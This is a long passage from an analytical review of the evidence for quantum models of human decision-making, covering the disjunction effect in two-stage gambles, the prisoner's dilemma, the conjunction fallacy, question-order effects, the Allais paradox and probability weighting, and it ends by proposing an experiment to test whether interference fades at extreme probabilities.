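*The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) reports the largest study of the gamble. The first experiment closely followed the original but used five stakes, from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200. The same people answered all versions in random order, and they showed no disjunction effect at any stake. In the second experiment, 1,119 people completed the task and 822 passed the attention checks. Some first answered the questions where the first gamble's result was known and then those where it was unknown, and the rest did the reverse.

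Broekaert and colleagues also tabulated how often each combination of three answers occurred in their own and earlier experiments. The acceptance rates below are calculated from those frequencies, except for the separate groups, whose rates they report directly. The implied interference is the unknown rate minus the average of the two informed rates.

| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Unknown | Implied interference |
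|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | −0.28 |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 213 | 69% | 57% | 38% | −0.25 |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, third experiment | 35 | 80% | 38% | 43% | −0.16 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal, coin experiment | 55 | 64% | 47% | 39% | −0.17 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | +0.05 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | +0.01 |
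| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown result first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | +0.09 |

The average term across the last five rows, weighted by the number of people, is about +0.03, whereas the quarter law predicts −0.25. The aversion principle, which makes the predicted term negative, also fails, since the largest sample accepted the uncertain game more often than either of the known ones. A model with a free angle can produce either sign, so neither these results nor the original −0.28 is evidence for or against it.

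The fourth row comes from *The disjunction effect reexamined* (Lambdin and Burdsal, 2007), which argues that only people who would play after both results can show a violation of the sure-thing principle, so a test has to look at those individuals. By this standard, 26 of Tversky and Shafir's 98 participants violated the principle, because they played after a win and after a loss but not without knowing the result. Another 4 did the reverse.

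Broekaert and colleagues object that a single set of answers does not reveal a fixed preference if people answer partly at random. The original data support this objection. If each of the 98 people had decided independently on each occasion, with the group's probability of playing, then 98 × 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64 ≈ 25.5 of them would have shown the first pattern and about 4.5 the second, which adds up to the 30 observed. The observed count for each of the eight possible combinations of answers is within about one person of the count calculated this way. The individual answers therefore give no information beyond the three percentages, and they do not identify a group of people who reliably violate the principle.

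The percentages also depend on who takes part and the order in which they see the conditions. Broekaert and colleagues divided their sample by how often people accepted a single game that didn't follow an earlier one. The 393 people who always accepted showed no significant effect. Among the other 429, those who saw the unknown-result condition first accepted the second game significantly more often when the first result was unknown than when it was known. Those who saw the known-result conditions first accepted it slightly less often when the result was unknown, which is the original effect, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.045, or 0.062 with a correction for tied scores).

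All of these games were fair coin tosses. Broekaert and colleagues varied the stakes but not the odds, so the data cannot show whether the effect shrinks as the event probability approaches zero or one.

### Is an unknown result a blend of the known ones?

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, argue that the pattern in the group percentages has no bearing on decision theory. Suppose half of a population would play again only after hearing of a win, and the other half only after hearing of a loss. Then 50% play again after hearing of a win, 50% play again after hearing of a loss, and nobody plays again without knowing the result. This is a strong disjunction effect, but nobody has violated the sure-thing principle, because nobody would play in both cases. The law of total probability also holds, because telling people the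 result creates a different situation.

They derive a condition that does follow from the sure-thing principle. If 90% would play after a win and 80% after a loss, then at least 70% would play after either, and the principle requires those people to play in ignorance too. In general, for acceptance rates $x_W$, $x_L$ and $x_U$ after a win, after a loss and without news,

$$x_W + x_L - 1 \;\le\; x_U \;\le\; x_W + x_L$$

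For the two-stage gamble, the lower limit is 0.69 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.28. The observed 0.36 is higher, so the percentages are compatible with a population in which everyone obeys the principle. The same is true of every other row in the table.

This argument covers experiments that reveal the result, but Gelastopoulos and Le Mens acknowledge that it does not apply to experiments that ask people to guess. Busemeyer, Wang and Lampert (2009) used such a task, in which people saw a face and decided whether to attack or withdraw. In some trials, they first classified the face as belonging to a good or a bad group. For narrow faces, people answered "good" 17% of the time and then attacked in 41% of those trials. They answered "bad" 83% of the time and then attacked in 63% of those trials. Overall, they attacked 59% of the time after classifying a narrow face, compared with 69% without the classification.

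The implied interference is +0.10, but for wide faces, which people called good 84% of the time, it was close to zero. The two kinds of face were about equally easy to classify, so the maximum interference allowed by the event probability was almost the same for both. In the two-path formula, only the angle can account for the difference. Tull and Ozawa's point about questions that change the person applies here too, since having to classify a face may well change how someone then treats it.

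### Quantum, Markov and logistic models

Broekaert and colleagues compared three models on their data from the second experiment. The classical Markov model assigns probabilities to four states, one for each combination of believing in a win or a loss and leaning towards playing or stopping. Probability then flows between the states at rates that depend on the stakes. The quantum model assigns amplitudes, rather than probabilities, to the same four states. The logistic model turns a weighted average of the utilities after a win and after a loss into a choice probability, without modelling movement between states.

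Each model had nine parameters for 30 acceptance rates, and Broekaert and colleagues fitted them separately to the more risk-averse and less risk-averse participants. The table shows each model's lack of fit, so lower values are better.

| Group | Logistic | Markov | Quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk averse | 62.2 | 71.0 | 19.0 |
| More risk averse | 61.0 | 52.8 | 23.2 |

With 30 rates and nine parameters, a correct model would score about 21 on average if the answers were independent. The quantum model's error is therefore roughly what chance would produce, which is a good result for a model of this size. Broekaert and colleagues conclude that explaining decisions satisfactorily sometimes requires quantum principles.

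The conclusion is too strong, because both classical rivals represent ignorance as an average of the two informed states, so no parameters would let them predict a rate outside the informed range. The quantum model could, partly because it includes an adjustable phase between "won" and "lost" for people who answered the known versions first. The comparison rules out only these two classical models, and it uses the same data to set the parameters and to judge the fit. Fitting the models to four of the stakes and predicting the fifth would have been a stricter test.

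Broekaert and colleagues also reject the prospect-theory explanation. It implies that the advantage of playing after a known result grows with the stakes, but people in their experiment accepted less often as the stakes rose. It also cannot explain why not knowing the result sometimes raised the acceptance rate. Their objection applies to the usual power-shaped value function and to two other shapes they tried.

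Haven and Khrennikova (2018), in *A quantum-probabilistic paradigm*, report that investment choices also violate the sure-thing principle, and explain this by interference. They reconstruct the investors' quantum state from the observed choices, so the model describes those choices but does not predict them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Shafir and Tversky found an effect of about the same size in the prisoner's dilemma. Players defected (betrayed the other player) on 97% of trials when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know the other's choice. If the other player is equally likely to defect or cooperate, the classical prediction for the unknown case is 0.905, so the implied interference is −0.275. This again seems to support the quarter law, which predicts a defection rate of about 65%.

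Interference between two paths cannot produce the 37% cooperation rate observed when players did not know the opponent's move. When they did know it, they cooperated on 3% or 16% of trials, depending on the move. If players consider both moves equally likely, the two paths to cooperation have probabilities of 0.015 and 0.08. The largest possible interference term is then 2√(0.015 × 0.08) ≈ 0.07, which allows a cooperation rate of at most 16%. Matching the observed rate would take a cosine of about 4, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. Under any other beliefs about the opponent, the two-path formula still cannot give a rate above 19%, the sum of the two rates for informed players.

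The problem is easy to miss because the formula for defection, taken alone, gives a plausible cosine of −0.30. When Busemeyer and a colleague repeated the experiment, players cooperated 9% of the time against a known defector, 16% against a known cooperator and 34% without information. Quantum interference could raise that last rate to at most 25%. The quarter law comes close to the observed rate only because it ignores this limit, which follows from the quantum derivation.

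A classical model avoids this difficulty. In Nasu and Maruyama's model, the overall defection rate is 63% if 10% of players are certain their opponent will defect, 10% are certain their opponent will cooperate, and the unsure 80% defect 56% of the time. The 56% is fitted to the data, but researchers could test the model by asking players how sure they are and checking whether the unsure ones cooperate more.

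Nasu and Maruyama also describe two earlier classical attempts. Xin and colleagues added a measure of subjective uncertainty to a Markov model, and Moreira and Wichert tried networks with hidden variables. The networks could match the observed rates but became increasingly complex, and no single simple network covered both the informed and the uninformed players.

Results from the prisoner's dilemma are evidence against the sure-thing principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's condition requires at least 0.97 + 0.84 − 1 = 81% of uninformed players to defect, well above the observed 63%. If each choice expresses a settled preference, some players would have defected in both informed cases but cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice. That contradicts expected utility theory but not classical probability.

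### The conjunction fallacy

Quantum models also address judgements about events that remain uncertain. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is a fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The fallacy has replicated more reliably than the disjunction effect in gambles. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, 2021), a preregistered replication, found that it persisted when the questions asked for frequencies and when the wording was less ambiguous.

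In the quantum account, people judge a conjunction by considering its parts in turn, starting with the more likely one. Suppose the arrow for Linda lies 18.4 degrees from the "feminist" axis, which gives a 90% chance of "feminist". The "bank teller" axis lies 60 degrees from the "feminist" axis, on the side away from the arrow, so it is 78.4 degrees from the arrow. The direct chance of "bank teller" is cos²(78.4°) ≈ 4%. Going through "feminist" first gives 0.9 × cos²(60°) ≈ 22%, because thinking of Linda as a feminist makes it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. The paths through "feminist" and "not feminist" add up to 30%, and an interference term of −26 points reduces this total to the direct judgement of 4%.

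These angles are chosen to produce the fallacy, but the account also makes a prediction that holds for any angles that produce it. Saying yes to "bank teller" and then to "feminist" can never be more likely than saying yes to "bank teller" alone. The fallacy requires saying yes in the opposite order to be more likely than saying yes to "bank teller" alone. So the account predicts that if an experimenter asks the two questions separately, more people will say yes to both when "feminist" comes first.

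In 2016, Thomas Boyer-Kassem, Sébastien Duchêne and Eric Guerci tested the account by asking such questions in both orders. They also tested a prediction of the simplest models, in which each answer has a single axis. These models predict that the share of people who say yes to B after saying yes to A equals the share who say yes to A after saying yes to B, because both depend only on the angle between the two axes. The results disagreed with the quantum predictions, and the researchers concluded that this account of the fallacy probably fails. Models with several axes for each answer don't make the equal-shares prediction, but they still require an order effect.

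Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and Selena Russo proposed another rival explanation, in which people respond to how strongly the description of Linda supports each statement, not to how probable the statement is. They argued that their experiments contradicted the quantum account. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues replied in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* with a proof that the quantum model is consistent with the main results. The proof shows that the experiments do not refute the model, but it does not show that the model predicted them. Some classical models also produce the fallacy by adding random noise to ordinary probabilities.

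### Question order and the QQ equality

The best evidence for quantum models of judgement comes from opinion polls. Asking about Clinton before Gore changes the answers, and quantum models explain this by treating the questions as incompatible. In 2014, Zheng Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Busemeyer tested a further prediction, the QQ ("quantum question") equality. Under this equality, the chance of giving the same answer to both questions, either two yeses or two noes, does not depend on their order.

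The proof is short. Let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of the arrow along the axes for "yes to A", and let $Q$ do the same for "yes to B". The chance of answering yes to A and then yes to B comes from the combined operation $PQP$, and the chance of two noes from the same expression with $1-P$ and $1-Q$. Their sum is

$$PQP + (1-P)(1-Q)(1-P) = 1 - P - Q + PQ + QP$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so asking B first gives the same total. The result holds for any arrow, any angle and any number of axes. In the Clinton and Gore poll, 49% said yes to both and 29% said no to both when Clinton came first. With Gore first, the shares were 56% and 21%. The total was about 78% in both orders, although the first share rose by seven points and the second fell by eight.

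Wang and colleagues tested the equality on 70 national surveys in the United States, most with more than 1,000 respondents, and on two laboratory experiments. The equality holds trivially when question order has no effect, but across the whole set, order changed the answers by more than chance would. Departures from the equality were no larger than sampling error. An older poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson did violate it. Wang and colleagues attributed the violation to background information that the interviewers gave along with the questions, which the derivation does not allow for.

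This prediction follows from the theory alone, has no free parameters, and could have failed in any of the surveys. Models of the disjunction effect make no comparable prediction, because modellers choose the angle after seeing the result.

However, the success does not single out quantum theory, because classical models can satisfy the equality too, as David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder showed in 2018. For example, suppose 50% of people would say yes to A and 70% to B, with 45% saying yes to both and 25% no to both. Suppose also that 30% of people simply repeat their first answer when asked the second question, perhaps to appear consistent.

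| Order | Yes to both | No to both | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 46.5% | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 32.5% | 79% |
| B first | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 52.5% | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 26.5% | 79% |

The order of the questions changes the answers by six points, but the total share of matching answers stays the same. The 30% who repeat their first answer always give matching answers, so they add the same amount to that total whichever question comes first. Quantum modellers can fairly say that they predicted this regularity, whereas classical modellers explained it afterwards. That matters for the quantum programme's reputation, but we cannot use a poll that satisfies the equality to distinguish between the two explanations.

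The surveys do not support the attraction factor either. The QQ equality concerns two questions asked in sequence and follows from the geometry of measurement. It does not involve the alternation law, the quarter law or the limit on interference at extreme probabilities, so quantum decision theory could be wrong about all three even if the equality held in every poll.

### When people repeat their answers

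Someone who says that Clinton is honest, and then answers the question about Gore, will probably say again that Clinton is honest. In 2014, Andrei Khrennikov, Irina Basieva, Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Busemeyer showed that the standard quantum measurements cannot combine this habit with an order effect. If people always repeat their answer to A after answering B, then the answer to B must leave the arrow on the axes for their answer to A. For a yes to A and a yes to B, this means

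$$QP = PQP$$

Reversing the order of the factors leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so it must also leave the left-hand side unchanged, which gives $QP = PQ$. The two questions are then compatible, so their order cannot matter. A quantum model with standard measurements therefore cannot reproduce both the order effect and the repeated answers.

Busemeyer and Wang gave up the repeated answers. Their 2017 experiment supports this choice where people waver, but not where they reliably repeat themselves.

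Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, instead change the measurements. In the model they favour, the two questions are compatible, but answering one alters the person's beliefs in a way that depends on the order. The answers can then be repeatable and still show an order effect. They note that physicists hardly ever use measurements of this type, so the model no longer relies on a standard tool from physics.

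With this change, the measurements may either satisfy or violate the QQ equality. Fuyama and colleagues count this as an advantage, since some data on how readers respond to literature violate the equality and the standard measurements cannot describe them. But a model that allows both outcomes no longer predicts that the equality holds in opinion polls, as Wang and colleagues found, and would need a further reason to explain it.

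If the questions themselves are compatible, the order effect also no longer depends on the feature that separates quantum from classical probability. Fuyama and colleagues point out that classical measurements can also produce order effects if they disturb the person.

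## What do people do at extreme probabilities, and which models predict it?

The two-stage bets used only even odds, so the evidence about extreme probabilities comes mainly from single gambles with stated odds. In those gambles, people often react strongly to small changes in probability near 0 or 1. These reactions look like the opposite of fading, but the two-mode limit applies to the utility factor $f$, not to the stated odds.

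### The certainty effect and the Allais paradox

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of people took the sure amount. When they divided both probabilities by four, making the choice one between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000. Expected utility theory does not allow this reversal, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to a guaranteed outcome the certainty effect. Later researchers call this kind of reversal the common-ratio effect.

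Maurice Allais had proposed a similar pair of questions in 1953. In the first, option A is 100 million francs for sure, and option B is a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C is an 11% chance of 100 million, and option D is a 10% chance of 500 million. The second question removes an 89% chance of 100 million from both options, so expected utility theory requires people to choose either A and C or B and D. When John Conlisk gave 236 people a dollar version in 1989, 44% chose A and D, and 7% chose B and C.

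The paradox depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". In a manuscript version with two more experiments, people who chose A and D outnumbered those who chose B and C by about three to one when the payoffs were hypothetical, but B and C were slightly more common when the payoffs were real. In Conlisk's own pilot with small real payoffs, 4% chose A and D and 6% chose B and C. The pattern also tends to reverse when option B shifts equal amounts of probability to the best and worst outcomes, whereas Allais shifted ten times as much to the best.

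### Could the certainty effect be noise?

Random error alone can produce part of the common-ratio effect. Suppose people follow expected utility theory but choose by the logistic rule, and 80% of them take the sure amount. Dividing both probabilities by four cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter of its size, so choices become more random. The share taking the safer option falls to 59%, even though nobody's preference has changed.

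McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues therefore asked 900 people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them (*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, 2024). They found no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky described.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations have biases of their own. They propose counting only cases where the majority switches sides, because logistic noise can move a share towards 50% but not past it. Kahneman and Tversky's fall from 80% to 35% meets this criterion, as do 41% of the 143 experimental designs collected by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*. Another 7% show a majority switching in the opposite direction. In the data of McGranaghan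 and colleagues, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the difference to earlier researchers mostly using gambles from a narrow range of payoffs and probabilities in which the effect is strong.

The certainty effect therefore occurs for some gambles, but its reported size depends partly on which gambles researchers chose. Prospect theory may not fully describe it. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of gambles and found regularities that no prominent model explains.

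### Probability weighting near the endpoints

Prospect theory attributes the certainty effect to the weighting function. With Tversky and Kahneman's median $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains, a 1% chance gets a weight of

$$w(0.01) = \frac{0.01^{0.61}}{\left(0.01^{0.61} + 0.99^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}} = \frac{0.0603}{1.0903} \approx 0.055$$

and a 99% chance gets a weight of about 0.91. In absolute terms, the 1% chance gains only 4.5 percentage points, but that makes its weight 5.5 times the true probability. At 0.1% the absolute gain is 1.3 points, and the weight is 14 times the probability. The distortion therefore vanishes at the endpoints in absolute terms, while the ratio grows without limit.

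Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shape to diminishing sensitivity. Impossibility and certainty act as reference points, and a change in probability matters less the further it is from either of them. For example, raising the probability of winning a prize from 0.9 to 1 has more effect than raising it from 0.6 to 0.7.

Tversky and Kahneman's own measurements at extreme probabilities follow their formulas only roughly. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 and a 1% chance of $400 at $12, while the fitted formulas give about $7 and $15. For a 99% chance of the same prizes, the median values were $188 and $377, while the formulas give $180 and $360, so the formulas underweight probabilities close to certainty more than the students did. Tversky and Kahneman warn that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

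The weighting function alone does not explain why people usually choose A and D in Allais's original questions. With the median exponent of 0.88 for the value function, prospect theory predicts that people will choose B over A, because 500 million has about four times the value of 100 million. With the same weights, the theory predicts A and D only if the exponent is below 0.24. Stott's estimate of 0.19 is low enough, but most earlier estimates are not.

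### Why this does not refute the limit on interference

The certainty effect would contradict the two-mode limit only if it moved a choice probability away from $f$ by more than the smaller of $f$ and $1-f$. The odds in a gamble can be extreme even when $f$ is not, as in another pair of gambles from Kahneman and Tversky. Given a 0.1% chance of 6,000 or a 0.2% chance of 3,000, 73% of people took the chance of 6,000. Both gambles have an expected value of 6, so the ratio rule gives $f = 0.5$. The measured attraction factor is +0.23, which is within the limit of 0.5 for this pair. The result is compatible with interference, but the 73% share would also fit many other theories.

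In the combined model of Kovalenko and colleagues, the attraction factor hardly contributes to these effects. Their experiment had payoffs of up to 100, so Kahneman and Tversky's first pair has to be scaled down to payoffs of 40 and 30. With the fitted values, the utility factor is 0.37 for an 80% chance of 40 against a sure 30, and 0.53 for a 20% chance of 40 against a 25% chance of 30. The predicted majority switches sides, as in the original experiment, but by a smaller margin. The attraction factor changes the first prediction by only about 0.03 percentage points, so the weighting function produces the whole switch.

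Behaviour at extreme stated odds therefore tests the prospect-theory half of the model. If the weighting function is wrong at 1%, then $f$ is wrong, but the limit on $q$ could still be right.

### Models in which the error is largest at the ends

Some rivals predict the opposite shape, with distortions that are largest at 0 and 1. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases. Each memory carries a mark for whether the event happened, and with a small probability $d$ the person misreads the mark. If the event's true share is $P$, the person reads a fraction $1-d$ of the real cases correctly and mistakes a fraction $d$ of the others for real ones. The average estimate is

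$$P(1-d) + (1-P)d = P + d(1-2P)$$

With $d = 0.1$, people on average estimate a true probability of 1% as 10.8%, and one of 99% as 89.2%. At 50% the errors cancel. The bias is greatest for events that never happen or always do, because misreading can then push the estimate in only one direction.

The model has further consequences. If someone judges several mutually exclusive events separately, each judgement picks up its own share of noise, so the estimates for $n$ events add up to $(n-1)d$ more than the estimate for the combined event. In other sums the noise cancels. For any two events, the estimates should on average satisfy

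$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

whatever the value of $d$. Costello and Watts found averages close to zero in their experiments, even though the four separate estimates were biased. This is a good result for the model, since it had no parameter to adjust. It concerns judgements of how likely something is, however, and a person who reads "100%" on a screen has no need to search their memory.

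The same arithmetic applies to choices under the "trembling hand" rule, or tremble model, with its constant probability $e$ of picking the wrong option. If a fraction $f$ would choose the gamble without errors, the observed share is

$$p = f(1-e) + (1-f)e = f + e(1-2f)$$

This is the Costello and Watts formula with a different meaning. It conflicts with two-mode interference, which can at most double a utility factor. For $f = 0.01$ and an error rate $e$ of 5%, the tremble model predicts that 5.9% of people choose the gamble, while interference allows at most 2%. A few careless participants could therefore make the two-mode limit look false. At this error rate, the tremble model's prediction exceeds the limit whenever $f$ is below about 4.5%. An experimenter can estimate $e$ from questions in which one option is plainly better, but only if the error rate is constant. That is doubtful, because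 people waver more over some gambles than others.

The table compares the four shapes in percentage points, and each column refers to a different probability. The two interference columns give the largest possible effect in either direction, and the last two give predicted effects. The square-root column uses the invented gambler who accepts a second bet 60% of the time after a known win and 50% after a known loss.

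| Probability | Two-mode limit (utility factor) | Square-root ceiling (event probability) | Weighting function (outcome probability) | Noise with a 10% error rate (judged probability, or utility factor for trembles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 3.5 | +1.3 | +10.0 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.9 | +4.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 32.9 | +8.6 | +8 |
| 50% | 50 | 54.8 | −7.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 32.9 | −18.8 | −8 |
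| 99% | 1 | 10.9 | −7.8 | −9.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

As the probability falls from 1% to 0.1%, the two-mode limit shrinks by a factor of 10, the square-root ceiling and the weighting function both shrink by a factor of a little over 3, and noise barely changes. If a distortion faded by a factor of 3, the rate alone would not show whether it came from interference with a rare event or from ordinary probability weighting.

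### Which shape do the data follow?

For outcome probabilities, the data favour distortions that disappear at 0 and 1. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares several models in which the brain stores a probability as a noisy signal and then infers the probability from it. If the signal is equally precise everywhere, the models pull their estimates inwards most strongly at 0 and 1. If it is most precise near 0 and 1, the distortion disappears there and the weighting function has its familiar inverted-S shape.

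They fitted these models to three sets of data. In the first, 86 people judged what percentage of the dots on a screen had a given colour. In the second, 75 people priced gambles, and the third contained 187,150 choices by 153 people. In all three, a model with a freely fitted pattern of precision had the most precision near 0 and 1, and the equal-precision model fitted worse. The free model is very flexible, but it still performed better when they counted all of its 400 or so grid values as parameters. In the choice data, it also performed better than Prelec's weighting function.

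A further experiment with 26 people suggests the curve is not fixed. Tong and colleagues showed them dot patterns whose percentages clustered around two values, and their judgements moved towards those values. Showing people mainly extreme probabilities might therefore change the distortion being measured.

Noise still affects judgements. According to *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, random answers on a scale from 0 to 1 push the average towards 0.5, and biases are smaller in tasks that reduce this problem. Tong and colleagues also found some inward pull at the boundaries, but it accounted for only a minor part of the distortion.

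Recent work on large sets of choices also supports probability weighting. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 choices on 13,006 pairs of gambles. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, a computer search for formulas that fit 8,931 of these problems rediscovered expected utility theory and prospect theory. The most accurate formula kept power functions for both utility and probability, and compared the gambles only by their advantages over each other. A prospect-theory formula predicted preferences with 82.4% accuracy, about the same as a neural-network version. But a model could reach this overall accuracy and still make large errors on the few problems with a 1% or 99% chance.

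All these results concern odds that people read. When people learn the odds by trying the options, rare events seem to count for less. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a 10% chance of losing 32 against a sure loss of 3. Most people who read the odds take the sure loss, but most who click a button and watch results appear take the gamble. For events with a probability of 5% or less, choices differ by an average of 13.3 percentage points between reading the odds and learning them from experience.

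Part of the reason is that small samples often miss rare events. Someone who draws ten times from that gamble has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* reports that merely mentioning a rare event also seems to give it more weight. *Experience and rationality under risk* adds that the original studies measured differences in choices, not in weighting functions, so they do not show that learning from experience reverses the shape of the weighting curve.

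The gap between people who read the odds and people who sample the gamble is hard to reconcile with quantum decision theory's account of information, in which the attraction factor $q$ decays towards zero as people learn more. In Hertwig and Wulff's example, the expected losses are 3.2 and 3, which gives the gamble a utility factor $f$ of 0.48. Readers mostly refuse the gamble, so its $q$ is negative. People who sampled it mostly accept it, so its $q$ is positive, and exponential decay cannot produce that change of sign. A defender could reply that people who never saw the loss also value the gamble differently, which changes $f$. That is plausible, but then $f$ has to be calculated from the results each person saw, not the stated odds.

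### Has anyone tested the fading?

The combined model has the fading built in. Kovalenko and colleagues multiply the attraction factor by $\min(f, 1-f)$, so their fitted interference has to vanish at the ends whatever people chose. Researchers could turn this assumption into a question by adding one parameter:

$$q_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2\min(f_A, 1-f_A)\big)^{\kappa}\,\tanh\big(a(U_A - U_B)\big)$$

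At $\kappa = 1$ this is the published formula. At $\kappa = 0$ the interference does not fade, but a modeller would have to truncate probabilities that fall below 0 or above 1. A modeller could fit $\kappa$ to the existing Berlin choices or to choices13k, but the result would be informative only if enough pairs have utility factors near 0 or 1. With the fitted steepness, a utility factor of 0.1 requires a difference in value of about 5.9, a quarter of the value of the largest prize in the Berlin experiment.

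Favre and colleagues came closer to a test because they measured $q$ at many values of $f$. But they left out unanimous choices, and their gambles had a low $f$ only when the chance of winning was 5% or 10%. Larger prizes would not solve the second problem as long as the alternative is a sure amount. If a gamble's expected value is a ninth of the sure amount, its prize exceeds the sure amount only when the chance of winning is below one in nine. Otherwise, even the winner gets no more than the sure amount, so nobody has a reason to gamble.

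Choices between two risky options avoid this. In a choice between a 90% chance of 10 and an 80% chance of 101.25, the ratio rule gives the option with the smaller prize a utility factor $f$ of 0.1. In a choice between a 2% chance of 450 and a 90% chance of 90, the option with the larger prize has the factor of 0.1. In both pairs, two-mode interference predicts that at most 20% of people choose the option with the low factor. However, $f$ still comes from a formula, and a critic can always propose a different one.

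The gambling experiments described earlier do not show how people choose when the event's probability is extreme, because they kept the first bet at even odds. In the prisoner's dilemma and the face-classification task, the experimenters did not vary the event's probability, which came from the participants' own beliefs.

### An experiment that would test it

A two-stage bet can test both kinds of fading without a formula for $f$. People first draw a ball from a box of 100, in which 50, 10 or 1 of the balls win. Only half of the people learn the result. Everyone then decides whether to accept a second bet, with real money at stake. If the classical law of total probability holds, both groups should accept at the same rate, so the difference between their rates measures $f$ directly.

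A pilot study would set the prizes in the second bet so that about 10%, 50% or 90% of informed people accept, at roughly the same rate after a win as after a loss. If $x$ is that common rate and $b$ the chance of winning the first bet, the two-path formula and the alternation law together give

$$|q| \le 2\sqrt{b(1-b)}\;\min(x,\ 1-x)$$

Equal acceptance rates after a win and a loss also remove the effect of probability weighting from the classical prediction. Any weighted average of two equal rates is that same rate, so the prediction for uninformed people is the same whether they treat a 1% chance as 1% or as 5.5%. Trembles affect both groups equally and cancel out. These rival models therefore predict that the uninformed group will accept exactly as often as the informed group in every version.

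The next table lists five versions of the experiment. The third column is the limit from the formula, and the fourth assumes that interference always lowers acceptance by half of that limit. The fifth applies the quarter law, which lowers acceptance by 25 points, or to zero if it starts below 25. All effects are in percentage points. The last column gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the fourth column at the 5% significance level.

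| Informed acceptance rate | Chance of winning the first bet | Two-mode limit | Half the limit | Quarter law | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| 50% | 10% | 30 | 15 | 25 | 170 |
| 50% | 1% | 10 | 5 | 25 | 1,560 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 430 |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 25 | 680 |

The whole design needs a little under 6,000 people if each makes only one decision. One decision per person is safer because the disjunction effect disappeared when Tversky and Shafir put all the versions on one page. At a 1% chance of winning, only about 16 of the 1,560 informed people would win. That is enough because winners are such a small share of the informed group that their choices barely affect its overall acceptance rate.

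A fall in acceptance from 90% to 65% among uninformed people would refute two-mode interference but not the quarter law. A fall that shrinks from 25 points to 15 and then 5 as a win becomes less likely would support the square-root law. However, the limit depends on how likely people feel the event is. If a stated 1% feels like 5.5%, the limit in the third row rises from 10 to 23 points. Comparing informed acceptance rates of 10%, 50% and 90% at even odds is therefore the cleaner test.

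The test in the first row should be run first, because it costs little and could make the rest unnecessary. If uninformed people accept as often as informed people at even odds, as in some of the larger recent studies, there is no effect that could fade at extreme probabilities.

In that case the prisoner's dilemma is a better setting, because defection drops more there. The experimenter could draw each partner's move from a box of recorded moves and tell players what share of them are cooperative. With the informed cooperation rates that Shafir and Tversky found, the limit on uninformed cooperation is 16% if half of the recorded moves are cooperative and 4.5% if only 1% are. Uninformed cooperation would probably exceed the limit in the first condition, as it did in their data.

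A clear success in the two-stage bet could rule out Nasu and Maruyama's classical model only if the model's supporters had said beforehand how the share of unsure people changes with the odds.
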